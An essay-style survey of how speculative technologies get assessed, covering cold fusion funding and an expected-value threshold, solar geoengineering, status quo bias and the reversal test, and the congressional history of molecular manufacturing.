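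ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, ran the first of these programmes. ARPA-E (2022) asked whether the field should move forward or whether it does "conclusively not show promise". In February 2023 the agency announced $10 million for eight projects (Nuclear News, *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions*, 2023). It encouraged teams to look for particles from nuclear reactions more than for heat, which is easy to mismeasure. ARPA-E (2025) lists $1.15 million for Texas Tech University, partly to offer the other teams advanced particle detection.

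Recent experiments have tested a more modest claim than the one made in 1989. The University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes work there by Curtis Berlinguette, who had led the Google-funded group's paper. His team fired deuterium into one side of a palladium target, which causes some ordinary fusion, and used an electrochemical cell to force more deuterium in from the other side. The extra fuel raised the fusion rate by 15% on average. The team counted neutrons and did not measure heat. The reactor produced less than a ten-billionth of the energy it consumed, according to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025).

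*Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement with much slower ions and foils of palladium and titanium. The fusion rate should fall exponentially as the ions slow down, but it levelled off below a collision energy of about 2,500 electron volts. At 250 electron volts, the lowest energy tested, the rate was more than 10¹⁸ times the prediction for bare nuclei. That ratio is so large mainly because the predicted rate is almost zero, and the actual rate is still far too small to be a source of energy. With the ion beam off and only the electrochemical cell running, the arrangement closest to that of Fleischmann and Pons, the proton signal fell to the background level.

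A Polish group led by Konrad Czerski had already seen a similar plateau using another method. Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* reports that Czerski welcomes the American result but disputes the explanation that electrons in the metal's damaged surface shield the nuclei from each other unusually well.

DARPA is now funding more work on fusion in solids. Its *Exploring Advances in Solid State Fusion* calls the events of 1989 a "fiasco" but argues that the possible benefits make it important to know for sure whether the subject has any substance. The programme aims for a million reactions a second in each gram of material, which would yield about a millionth of a watt, according to figures from its manager, Schenkel. He also helped to run the foil experiments and entered the field through Google's project, so the American revival depends on a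 fairly small circle of people.

In *The Thunderbird Reactor*, the head of the British Columbia laboratory writes that the field "has since been re-admitted to mainstream science". That is true of research on how metals affect fusion, which often goes by new names such as "solid state fusion". But the claim that a palladium cell can produce useful heat by itself is no better supported than before.

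### When a doubtful claim is worth studying

Google's researchers were not very confident that they would find cold fusion, but they thought the search was worthwhile because the world badly needed clean energy. Simple arithmetic shows when that kind of argument works.

Suppose a study costs C. It pays off only if the claim is true, which has probability p, and if the study then changes what happens, which has probability q. If both conditions hold, society gains B. The average gain is p × q × B, so the study is worth its cost when

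p × q × B > C, which is the same as p > C / (q × B).

Take a study that costs $10 million, about as much as ARPA-E's programme, and a claim that would bring $10 billion if it were true and people acted on it. Let q be 5%. Then q × B is $500 million, and $10 million divided by $500 million is 2%. The study is worth paying for if the claim has more than one chance in fifty of being true. Other assumptions give very different thresholds for the same $10 million:

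| Value if true and acted on (B) | Chance that the study changes the outcome (q) | Lowest p that justifies the study |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 10% |
| $1 billion | 5% | 20% |
| $10 trillion | 5% | 0.002% |

People tend to forget q, which is low when nobody with authority is waiting for the answer or when someone else would soon find it anyway. A reputation trap lowers it further, because even a sound positive result may be ignored, as Scaramuzzi's was in Rome. If q falls from 5% to 1%, a claim needs to be five times as likely before the same study is worth doing.

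The trap also leaves individual scientists with the risk of research that could benefit everyone. Society would share the benefits of a new energy source, but a scientist who looks for one and fails may lose their career. A study can therefore be a good use of public money and still find no scientist willing to do it. Price suggests a large prize for the first reliable replication to offset this risk.

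The formula leaves out some gains and losses. Google's project found no cold fusion, but it produced better instruments for measuring heat. A careless study, by contrast, may "confirm" something false and lead to more waste. A claim that passes the threshold may still go unfunded, because a funder with a fixed budget also has to ask whether the same $10 million would do more good elsewhere.

Price thinks an idea deserves serious attention if it has at least a 5% chance of being true, a threshold he considers generous to his opponents. Many of his critics thought cold fusion's chances were well below that. The judges who decided the bets against him were more open than some of those critics to the idea that the field deserved study.

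### Stakes, cranks and cheap tests

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that people have a moral duty to consider what will happen if they are wrong, and to be more careful when an error would be more serious. Hospital emergency departments admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Douglas rejects the idea that society should exempt scientists from this duty.

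Messinger and colleagues apply her argument to the 1989 panel, which concluded that there was no convincing evidence of a useful energy source. They say that, with so much at stake, the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence that nothing interesting was going on. They are right that the panel did not discuss what would be lost by missing a real effect. High stakes are a reason to look harder at a claim, though they do not make it more likely to be true. But the panel's advice to support a few careful experiments was close to what the formula implies, and hardly anyone could prove the absence of an effect that is said to come and go.

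One objection is that cranks can promise anything. If an inventor says that a machine is worth $10 trillion, as in the last row of the table, the threshold drops to one chance in 50,000, and nobody can reliably tell a claim with that chance from one with no chance. The inventor can always name a larger figure, so a funder who accepted such figures would have to study every proposal for a perpetual motion machine.

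Funders can protect themselves by estimating B on their own and counting only what the invention would add to the alternatives. They can also start with a cheap test. Take a claim with one chance in 200 of being true, and keep B at $10 billion and q at 5%. A full study would cost $10 million for an average gain of $2.5 million, so it would not be worthwhile. Suppose, however, that a $100,000 test passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. About one such claim in 19 will pass, and each that does will have about a 7% chance of being true. That is above the 2% threshold, so the full study becomes worthwhile. Testing every claim and fully studying those that pass costs an average of about $640,000 per claim, for an average gain of $2 million.

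The quality of the first test matters greatly. If false claims passed half the time, a pass would raise the chance that a claim is true to only 0.8%, and the funder should stop there. Heat measurements in cold fusion had roughly this weakness because small errors can look like success, which is a good reason for ARPA-E's preference for detecting particles.

ARPA-E planned to establish at least one repeatable experiment before supporting anything broader. DARPA's programme has two 18-month phases. Its teams have to demonstrate a thousand reactions a second per gram in the first phase, and a decision on whether to continue comes before the second.

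### Lending a reputation

Even a test that takes few resources needs someone respectable willing to run it. In the spring of 2012 Price told the astronomer Martin Rees that some of the subjects they wanted a new research centre to study had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered. With Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, they set up the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies dangers that could end or cripple civilisation.

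The founders meant the centre to be what Price calls a "reputational counterweight", using Cambridge's name and those of their distinguished supporters to make neglected risks more respectable. Researchers could then work out which risks needed attention and which they could safely ignore. In 2017 the centre held a workshop where people working on nanotechnology risk, AI risk, geoengineering and cold fusion described how their subjects' reputations had affected them. The standing of a subject's advocates has also mattered for molecular manufacturing.

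A famous scientist's support is not always enough to restore a subject's reputation. Schwinger had a Nobel Prize when he took up cold fusion in 1989, as did Willis Lamb, another physicist who proposed a mechanism for it, but neither could make it respectable. Another Nobel laureate had much more success with solar geoengineering.

### Solar geoengineering after 2006

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by putting sulphur particles into the stratosphere. Many climate scientists once considered the subject taboo, largely because they feared that the prospect of a cheap fix would give governments an excuse to put off cutting emissions.

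In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry for his work on ozone, published an essay in the journal *Climatic Change* on cooling the planet by putting sulphur into the stratosphere. He noted that air pollution harms people and ecosystems but also masks some of the warming caused by greenhouse gases, so cleaning it up would make the planet hotter. The sulphur might offset that extra warming. Crutzen wrote that deep cuts in emissions would be far better, but that hoping for them looked like "a pious wish". He argued that research on the alternative should not be taboo. The journal printed six critical commentaries beside the essay.

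In SRM360's *Different Takes*, a collection of reflections published twenty years later, the climate modeller Ben Kravitz recalls that when he entered the field in 2007, he read every paper ever published on geoengineering in a couple of days. Govindasamy Bala, who had begun modelling the idea in 1999, says that the number of papers "went through the roof" in the years after the essay. Britain's Royal Society published an assessment in 2009.

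The political scientist Ina Möller doubts that Crutzen's essay deserves so much credit, and points out that American officials had discussed the idea for decades. In 1965 the president's science advisers suggested spreading reflective particles over the oceans. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency considered putting sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and judged it too uncertain. In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences devoted a section of a report to geoengineering, and argued that it could be cheaper and easier to coordinate than widespread emission cuts. In 2003 and 2004 the US National Research Council, the US Defense Department and Britain's Tyndall Centre organised workshops and reports. Möller thinks these activities probably did at least as much as Crutzen to get research going, and that his prize made him an ideal figurehead for it.

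Her dates do show that officials could discuss geoengineering long before 2006. But the earlier discussions produced so little literature that a graduate student could read it in a few days, so official interest had not been enough to create a research field. The workshops of 2003 and 2004 make it hard to say how much of the later growth Crutzen caused. Most likely interest was already rising, and his essay made it safer for academics to join in.

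Crutzen also had an easier task than Schwinger. He was an atmospheric chemist writing about his own field, and climate modellers could start work on his proposal at once. Bala and his colleague Ken Caldeira had already published a simulation in 2000 that dimmed the sun by 1.8% to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. Cold fusion had no experiment that others could reliably repeat. A prominent supporter can persuade people to look at a subject, but they will soon leave if they find nothing to work on.

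The worry that research weakens the resolve to cut emissions is harder to settle. The formula does not include this possible harm in C, though it could be far larger than any grant. Carbon dioxide emissions were more than 25% higher in 2025 than in the year of Crutzen's essay, but they had been rising long before it, so the increase cannot show whether the research had this effect.

By 2026 several large national and international programmes had paid for research on solar geoengineering. Mark Lawrence, who wrote one of the six commentaries in 2006, says studies still suggest it could cool the planet by a degree Celsius or more, possibly at much lower cost than achieving the same cooling by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Scientists remain very unsure about its effects on rainfall, on particular regions and on the ozone layer. Since the first large programmes, funders have supported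 work on ethics, public opinion and international politics alongside the physical science, which Lawrence considers unusual for a major new technology. He thinks it is still too early to judge whether Crutzen was wise to break the taboo when he did.

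## Status quo bias and public attitudes to new technology

People may resist a technology even when nobody thinks it disreputable, because they often prefer things as they are. Economists and psychologists call this preference status quo bias when an option's only advantage is that it is already in place. The bias can hold back serious assessment because people may reject a technology they are offered, or may doubt that much will change and so see nothing to assess.

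### The experiments

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, most of them studying business. Each question described a decision and offered up to four options. Some students read a neutral version in which every option was new, while others read a version in which one option was already in place. In one question, the student inherits from a great-uncle either a sum of money to invest or a portfolio that already holds one of the investments on offer.

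Municipal bonds attracted 32% of the students who inherited money. The figure rose to 47% when the portfolio already held the bonds, and fell to 21% when it held something else. The groups were small, but most of the questions showed the same pattern. If N is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, the pooled results come close to two formulas:

share when the option is already in place = 0.17 + 0.83N

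share when another option is in place = 0.83N

When two options would otherwise split the vote evenly, the one already in place wins by about 59 to 41. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo.

The starting point also affected how much people allocated. Students playing a water commissioner had to divide scarce water between a town and nearby farms. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when the previous figure was 300,000, though the facts about demand were identical.

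These were imaginary decisions with no money at stake, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also examined real ones. Harvard's employees could change their health plan every year, but usually fewer than 4% did. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 belonged to the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 23% of recent arrivals. Some of the older members may have had a good reason to stay, since Blue Cross let them choose their own doctor. When a cheaper version of the plan appeared, hundreds of them moved to it.

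Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four questions from the 1988 study with American adults recruited online, 311 in one round and 316 in another. They calculated that the 1988 study was too small, with an average 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. The bias appeared again in questions about road-safety budgets, investments and college jobs, but it was weak or absent when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered.

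### Bias and reasonable caution

The car question suggests that some of the apparent bias is good sense. A buyer who wants another colour only has to tell the dealer and knows what will arrive. Someone who moves to another college has to find a home and new friends, and may dislike the job. People could have had such problems in mind even though they were not in the questions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had tried to rule this out by giving some students wordings that played down the difficulty of switching, and the answers barely changed.

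They accepted that sticking with the status quo can be rational. Switching may be more trouble than the better option is worth, which helps to explain why Americans still measure in feet and pounds. A worker may keep a poor job because finding a better one is slow and uncertain. Working out which option is best also takes time. But people also favor the status quo for reasons that don't make it a better option. They weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, defend their past choices, and regret harm they caused by acting more than the same harm from doing nothing.

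A survey of electricity customers in California shows how hard it can be to separate these motives. Researchers offered households six combinations of price and reliability. Among households with a reliable supply, 60% preferred to keep it and only 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that other households received. Among households with the less reliable service, 58% preferred to keep it and 6% wanted the reliable one. Some families had probably adapted to their supply, but it seems unlikely that most happened to have the service that suited them best.

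### The reversal test

An experimenter can detect status quo bias by changing which option is already in place, but nobody can do that to a whole society. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer an alternative. They imagine a safe, affordable genetic technique that raises human intelligence. Many people expect it to do more harm than good, because enhanced people might oppress everyone else, grow bored or invent worse weapons.

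Bostrom and Ord ask these opponents whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Nearly all would say no. Let W(x) stand for how well society does when average intelligence is x, and let d be a small change. The opponents now believe that

W(x) > W(x + d) and W(x) > W(x − d).

People who object to both raising and lowering human intelligence believe that the present level is a local peak, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so it would be a coincidence if the current level were one. These opponents need to explain why it is, and if they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

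Evolution might explain why a trait is already near its best level, as the size of the human heart probably is. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this applies to intelligence. A bigger brain once meant a greater risk of starvation and a more dangerous birth, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesarean sections. Opponents might also point to the cost of raising intelligence, such as rewriting school courses, though society would pay that once and keep the benefits permanently. Others might worry about unknown risks, but Bostrom and Ord reply that there may be unknown benefits too. For example, early hominids debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen music or medicine.

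People can oppose some proposals for good reasons rather than out of status quo bias. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would mean altering clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious gain.

Judging whether a change would do more harm than good still takes intuition, and status quo bias may distort that intuition too. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a double reversal test. Suppose a poison enters the water supply, nobody can remove it, and it will cause everyone mild brain damage. Doctors have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most people would want it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to stop this. But leaving the water alone produces the same result as using the therapy in a society that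 was never poisoned. People who would accept the therapy and then leave the water alone therefore have a strong reason to favour enhancement even without the poisoning.

The two situations differ because, by the time the poison fades, people have lived with the therapy for years and know whether it has side effects. Bostrom and Ord remove this difference by assuming from the start that the therapy is safe. For a real invention, somebody would first have to find out whether it is safe, which is much of the purpose of serious assessment.

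### Objections to the test

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues in *If and Then* (2007) that the reversal test puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. He thinks anyone who wants the public to prepare for a future technology should first show that it is likely, as climate scientists had to do for global warming. Bostrom and Ord instead require doubters to prove that they are not biased. Nordmann also objects that Bostrom and Ord offer a false choice between endorsing enhancement and believing that human nature is already perfect. He concedes in a note that this objection does not apply straightforwardly to the double reversal test, but he rejects that test's view of a person as a set of traits to adjust one at a time.

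His point about evidence is fair if the question is which technologies deserve attention. He calls ethical concern a scarce resource, and people who devote it to immortality have less left for the technologies they already use. But Bostrom and Ord ask whether enhancement would be good if it worked, which people can answer without believing that it will work. Improbable outcomes may also deserve some preparation when the stakes are high enough, as in the arithmetic for cold fusion. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, also defends speculation because it can raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

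Birch (2008), whose earlier work Bostrom and Ord had criticised, doubts in *Neoliberalising Bioethics* that traits such as intelligence lie on a single scale. He adds that more intelligence might threaten equality while less might threaten justice, so both changes could be bad for unrelated reasons. This is a good reply, but it is also the kind of explanation that Bostrom and Ord request. *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement* (Monro, 2021) gives another explanation, that the rich would probably get the treatment and the poor would suffer serious injustice. Bostrom and Ord had anticipated this worry. They ask whether the world would improve if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage, and suggest that public health services could provide the treatment cheaply.

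*The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues that the reversal test needs rewording, that its inventors overlooked one way of passing it, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they think. The philosopher Jacob Nebel went further in 2015, arguing that some preference for the status quo is fully rational, because existing things of value can deserve protection even when something slightly better could replace them.

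For transformative technologies, the most serious limit of the reversal test is that it proves less as the change gets larger, as Bostrom and Ord mention in a footnote. It is not surprising if the best level of something lies somewhere within a wide range. The test also requires something that can be increased or decreased. A voter can imagine slightly more or less intelligence, but nobody can say what the opposite of a first atomic bomb would be.

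People can also be biased in favour of the new. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias*, calls unwarranted optimism about science and technology "progress bias" and proposes a test for it too. He considers status quo bias at best one of many influences on attitudes to new technology. An assessor who checks only for excessive caution will miss over-optimism among inventors and investors.

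### Doubting that much will change

Someone can favour a technology in principle and still neglect it because they expect the future to resemble the present. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that people may anchor their forecasts as the students anchored their water allocations, by starting from a familiar figure and adjusting too little. Scientists do something similar. Over 90 years, 17 observers saw Uranus but failed to recognise it as a planet because they believed no planet could be there.

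The error is largest when growth is exponential, meaning that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 16 after four years, having grown by 8 in the last year. A person who expects it to keep adding 8 a year will predict that it reaches 64 ten years after the start, but it will reach 1,024.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria measured how badly people underestimate exponential growth in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975). They showed people the start of a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extend it by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give an answer below a tenth of the correct one. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growth improved their answers. Instruction did help in a 2020 study by Lammers, Crusius and Gast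 of Americans early in the coronavirus pandemic. People saw the spread of the virus as roughly linear, but instructions to avoid this error improved their estimates and increased their support for social distancing.

A forecaster can also assume exponential growth where there is none. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words using brain signals. The best speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or some five letters, a minute about four years later. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. With a twentyfold rise every four years, they would have passed ordinary speech by about 2014. In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported 62 words a minute with one patient, less than half the speed of normal conversation. The forecast was too optimistic,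 but a forecast that the devices would stay near five letters a minute would have been much further off.

Nordmann also criticised Bostrom for arguing that people should consider the possibility of human-level artificial intelligence by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann was right that uncertainty does not make two outcomes equally likely. But Bostrom needed only to show that the possibility was likely enough to justify thinking about it, and governments now commission reports on advanced AI.

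Surveys show a wide gap between what people in the field and the public expect from AI. The AI company Anthropic polled its own staff and American adults in August 2026 and published the results that October in *The AI expectations gap*. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it would improve. The public could be underestimating exponential growth, or people who choose to work at an AI company could be unusually hopeful about its products. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

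People can doubt that AI will advance quickly and still worry about it. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56% of the AI experts surveyed thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

### How attitudes reach officials

Officials rarely have a survey about a technology that does not exist yet. More often they have only a sense of how the subject will sound. Many proposals first become familiar through science fiction, which makes them easy to describe and to laugh at. Nordmann recalls that the public saw cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, as questionable or ludicrous. Equally extravagant promises became respectable when people attached them to nanotechnology, although fears of "grey goo" later gave that field an image problem too.

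An official who funds a study of something that sounds like science fiction may look foolish if it finds nothing, while one who ignores the subject will probably never have to explain why. In the experiments on regret, people blamed themselves more for a bad result when they had departed from routine. Samuelson and Zeckhauser add that reversing an earlier decision can look like an admission that it was wrong. Officials therefore have reasons to leave a subject alone even if they privately think it is important.

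Organised opposition reaches them more directly. On 3 November 2026 American voters decided local measures on data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, Political Wire reported that month, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

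These votes alone do not show status quo bias. Residents near a data centre bear its noise and pollution while most of the benefit goes elsewhere, so they can have sound reasons to oppose it. Beckstein (2014), in *Die Befangenheit zugunsten des Status quo in der Bioethik*, raises the same issue about Germans who distrust genetically modified crops, and looks to conservative political philosophy for reasons that might justify their distrust. The votes are also not an assessment of AI, since opposition can lead to controls on a technology even if no one has studied the larger questions it raises.

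### Whether concern or study comes first

Political scientists who study agenda-setting, the process by which some problems get attention and others do not, have mostly examined issues already in the news. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues the voters considered most important matched those the news media covered most, with a correlation above 0.9. That could mean that editors were following their readers. In the 1980s, Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder tested whether coverage influenced opinion by showing people altered television news programmes. Those who saw more stories about a problem usually came to think it more important.

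An issue needs more than concern to get onto a government's agenda. John Kingdon interviewed American officials and the people around them about health and transport in the late 1970s. He concluded that governments act when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment coincide. Specialists often prepare proposals years in advance, with little public attention, and wait for a favourable moment.

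Journalists have little to report about a technology that does not exist yet, so a small official inquiry may well come before any public concern. American presidential advisers wrote about reflecting sunlight in 1965, when few voters had probably heard of the idea. The private Berkeley inquiry into accelerator disasters also came before any public concern, but Brookhaven commissioned its much fuller review only after the fear became public.

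## Why some proposed technologies become academic fields: the case of molecular manufacturing

An official inquiry usually lasts a year or two, and then its members go back to their jobs. A technology that needs decades of work depends on a research field, with people who train students, apply for grants and check one another's results. Some proposed technologies acquire such a field within a few years, while others never do, even after inspiring books, conferences and a clause in an Act of Congress.

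Molecular manufacturing belongs to the second group. It is a proposal to build large objects with atomic precision, using programmable machines whose parts measure a few nanometres (billionths of a metre). Its supporters now usually call it atomically precise manufacturing.

### Ten fields and 29 factors

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied how academic fields that aim to build a technology become self-sustaining, meaning they can attract money and people without depending on one small group or funder. They examined artificial intelligence, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, genetic circuits, DNA nanotechnology (building tiny structures out of DNA), clean meat (grown from cells), molecular manufacturing, and an anti-ageing programme called Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence.

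Snodin and Kinniment drew up a list of 29 factors that might help a field grow and marked each one as on or off for every year, in most cases from 1920 to 2020. "Risk tolerant funding" was on if funders who accepted a real chance of failure were spending more than $1 million a year between them, in 1990 dollars. "Early prototypes exist" required a physical device that did at least part of what the final technology would do, such as a fusion reactor that produces some reactions but far too few for a power station. They also picked an origin year, when someone first deliberately explored the technology, and an establishment year, when the field first became self-sustaining. For quantum computing they chose 1996, when the US government first publicly asked for research proposals. Two years earlier, Peter Shor had discovered an algorithm that gave the technology obvious importance for national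 security.

Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining. They took 5 (genetic circuits), 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 (clean meat) years, a median of 18. The median slightly understates how long the process takes because it leaves out the two fields that had not become self-sustaining, one after 31 years and the other after 40. A statistical estimate that accounts for these two incomplete cases gives a mean of 31 years.

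In the 20 years before a field became self-sustaining, it tended to gain risk-tolerant funding, a network of researchers, practical designs and a prototype, and often a key paper. In all eight successes, the first prototype came between the origin year and the establishment year. Better fabrication methods often came earlier still. A field with fewer than 13 of the 29 factors was unlikely to become self-sustaining the next year, while one with more than 20 had a good chance.

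Most of the eight fields developed without the kind of prestigious advocate that solar geoengineering had in Paul Crutzen. A field also didn't need international competition, public familiarity or a government that thought it especially important. But all eight had risk-tolerant funding, which usually came from governments, often as ordinary grants for basic science.

A false claim can start a field. In 1951, a false report of controlled fusion convinced several governments that a race had begun, and they expanded their fusion research.

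Molecular manufacturing and the anti-ageing programme both lacked prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists. None of the eight successful fields had either problem when it became self-sustaining. Both failed fields had received risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more, so a lack of money does not explain the difference.

Two failures are very few to generalise from, and Snodin suspects that he and Kinniment knew of these two because futurists talk about them, which would bias the selection towards ambitious and disputed ideas. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, relying mostly on Wikipedia and web searches. The same person judged both the factors and the establishment year, and may have favoured a year in which several factors appeared together. Snodin found a suspicious spike in the data consistent with this bias, though the overall pattern held when he dropped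 three fields at random or shifted the dates by a few years. Some factors are also almost part of the definition of a field, since a field can hardly sustain itself without a handful of researchers who talk to each other.

Even perfect data of this kind could not establish causes. Hostile scientists might keep people from building prototypes, or the lack of prototypes might make scientists hostile. The history of molecular manufacturing gives some idea of which came first.

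### From a bestseller to a federal programme

The American engineer Eric Drexler published his first paper on molecular manufacturing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981. He reached a far larger audience in 1986 with a popular book, *Engines of Creation*. It described "assemblers", tiny mobile machines that would bond atoms together in almost any stable pattern and could copy themselves. Drexler also warned that self-copying machines could outcompete living things and consume the Earth's resources, a scenario that became known as grey goo.

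Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems*, followed in 1992. It replaced the roaming assemblers with a factory-like system in which rows of fixed devices bring reactive molecules together in a controlled order. He calculated that each device could position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres and perform more than a million operations a second, and that a factory full of them could make a one-kilogram object in less than three hours.

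A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each device places one atom per operation and performs a million operations per second, a factory needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices to assemble that kilogram in 10,000 seconds. Nobody could build that many one at a time, so the proposal depends on factories that make more factories. Drexler thought a production system could double its own capital in under 10,000 seconds. At that rate, ten doublings would multiply it by 1,024 in about 28 hours. Growth that fast would make goods, including weapons, extremely cheap.

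*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief investigation by the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that Drexler considers his case for the factories stronger than his case for the assemblers. The investigation relies heavily on his views, and its writer had once worked with him. But the distinction matters, because critics often attacked his 1986 proposal for assemblers and assumed they had also refuted his 1992 proposal for factories.

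In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme across ten federal agencies. Its first budget request, for fiscal year 2001, was $464 million. Politicians often described it in language close to Drexler's. The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), as introduced in the Senate, referred to building machines "atom-by-atom" and storing the Library of Congress on devices the size of a sugar cube. Most of the money, however, went to chemistry, electronics and new materials, and the first products on sale included sunscreens.

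In April 2000, while Congress was considering the first budget for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, *Wired* published an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that machines able to copy themselves could escape human control, and he urged scientists to give up some lines of research. The essay linked the word "nanotechnology" to a supposed threat to life on Earth, and chemists were using the same word to seek money for better materials.

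The best-known reply came from Richard Smalley, a leading champion of the initiative who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could not work. An assembler would have to control every atom around the reaction site, he argued, and the manipulators needed would not fit there. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The atoms would also stick to the manipulators, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

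Drexler answered that he had never proposed gripping individual atoms. His machines would hold reactive molecules in the right position so that they reacted through ordinary chemistry, much as the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins one building block to the next. Smalley replied that biological machinery works in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said that his factories would not use biological machinery. In his last letter, Smalley accused Drexler and his supporters of frightening children. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the exchange on 1 December 2003.

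Smalley and Drexler were partly arguing about different machines. Smalley's "fingers" objection was serious for an assembler that picks up single atoms, but weaker for a factory that moves molecules. He was right that Drexler had not shown which reactions would work in practice. None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed a decade later, including sceptics, said the exchange had settled whether molecular manufacturing is possible.

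### How Congress changed the question

Two days after that issue appeared, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act became law. It gave the initiative a permanent legal basis and ordered an outside study that was originally proposed as an inquiry into molecular manufacturing.

The advocates had a fair hearing in the House of Representatives. On 9 April 2003 its science committee took evidence on the social effects of nanotechnology from witnesses including Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which she had co-founded to promote Drexler's ideas. The House Science Committee's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) records two amendments that the committee accepted by voice vote on 1 May. David Wu's required a study of whether molecular-scale manufacturing was technically feasible, and Brad Sherman's required a study on safety. The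 committee rejected a proposal to reserve 5% of the programme's money for research on social and ethical questions.

The bill that came out of this meeting, the U.S. Congress' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), had a subsection headed "Study on molecular manufacturing" with four detailed tasks. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council study that eventually resulted, reprints the wording that became law, which differs greatly from the bill's.

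| House committee's bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|
| Study the feasibility of making materials and devices at the molecular scale, under the heading "molecular manufacturing" | Study the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly" for making them |
| Examine the state of the technology, the main barriers and the relevant research | Deleted |
| Seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing is feasible | Deleted |
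| If it is, estimate when it could reach commercial scale and recommend a research agenda | Deleted |
| Consider safety rules for self-replicating machines and their release into nature | Kept |
| Consider safety rules for the "distribution of molecular manufacturing development" | Deleted |
| Consider encryption, defensive technologies, artificial intelligence and the enhancement of the human brain | Kept, with "human brain extenders" reworded |
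| Finish the feasibility study within three years and the safety study within six | Do both as part of the first three-yearly review |

Self-assembly differs from the process Wu's amendment was meant to cover. In self-assembly, randomly moving molecules bump into one another and settle into a stable pattern, as water molecules do when they form ice. In molecular manufacturing, machines would control where each molecule goes. Under the new wording, the experts were to study whether self-assembly was possible, which nobody seriously doubted.

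Lawmakers removed the phrase "molecular manufacturing" wherever it appeared, along with every request for a verdict, a date or a plan. The printed bills do not show who wanted these changes or why. If the aim was to hide the dangers, it is odd that lawmakers kept the references to self-replicating machines. The final law called for safety standards for these machines but not for an assessment of whether anyone could build them.

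### What the 2006 review found

The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US government on behalf of the national academies, appointed a committee of 23 people. Most came from universities and companies, and one came from a community church in California. The committee had to review a programme that by then spent about $1.1 billion a year, compare America with its rivals, estimate the economic effects, and carry out the two special studies. In February 2005 it held a workshop on self-assembly.

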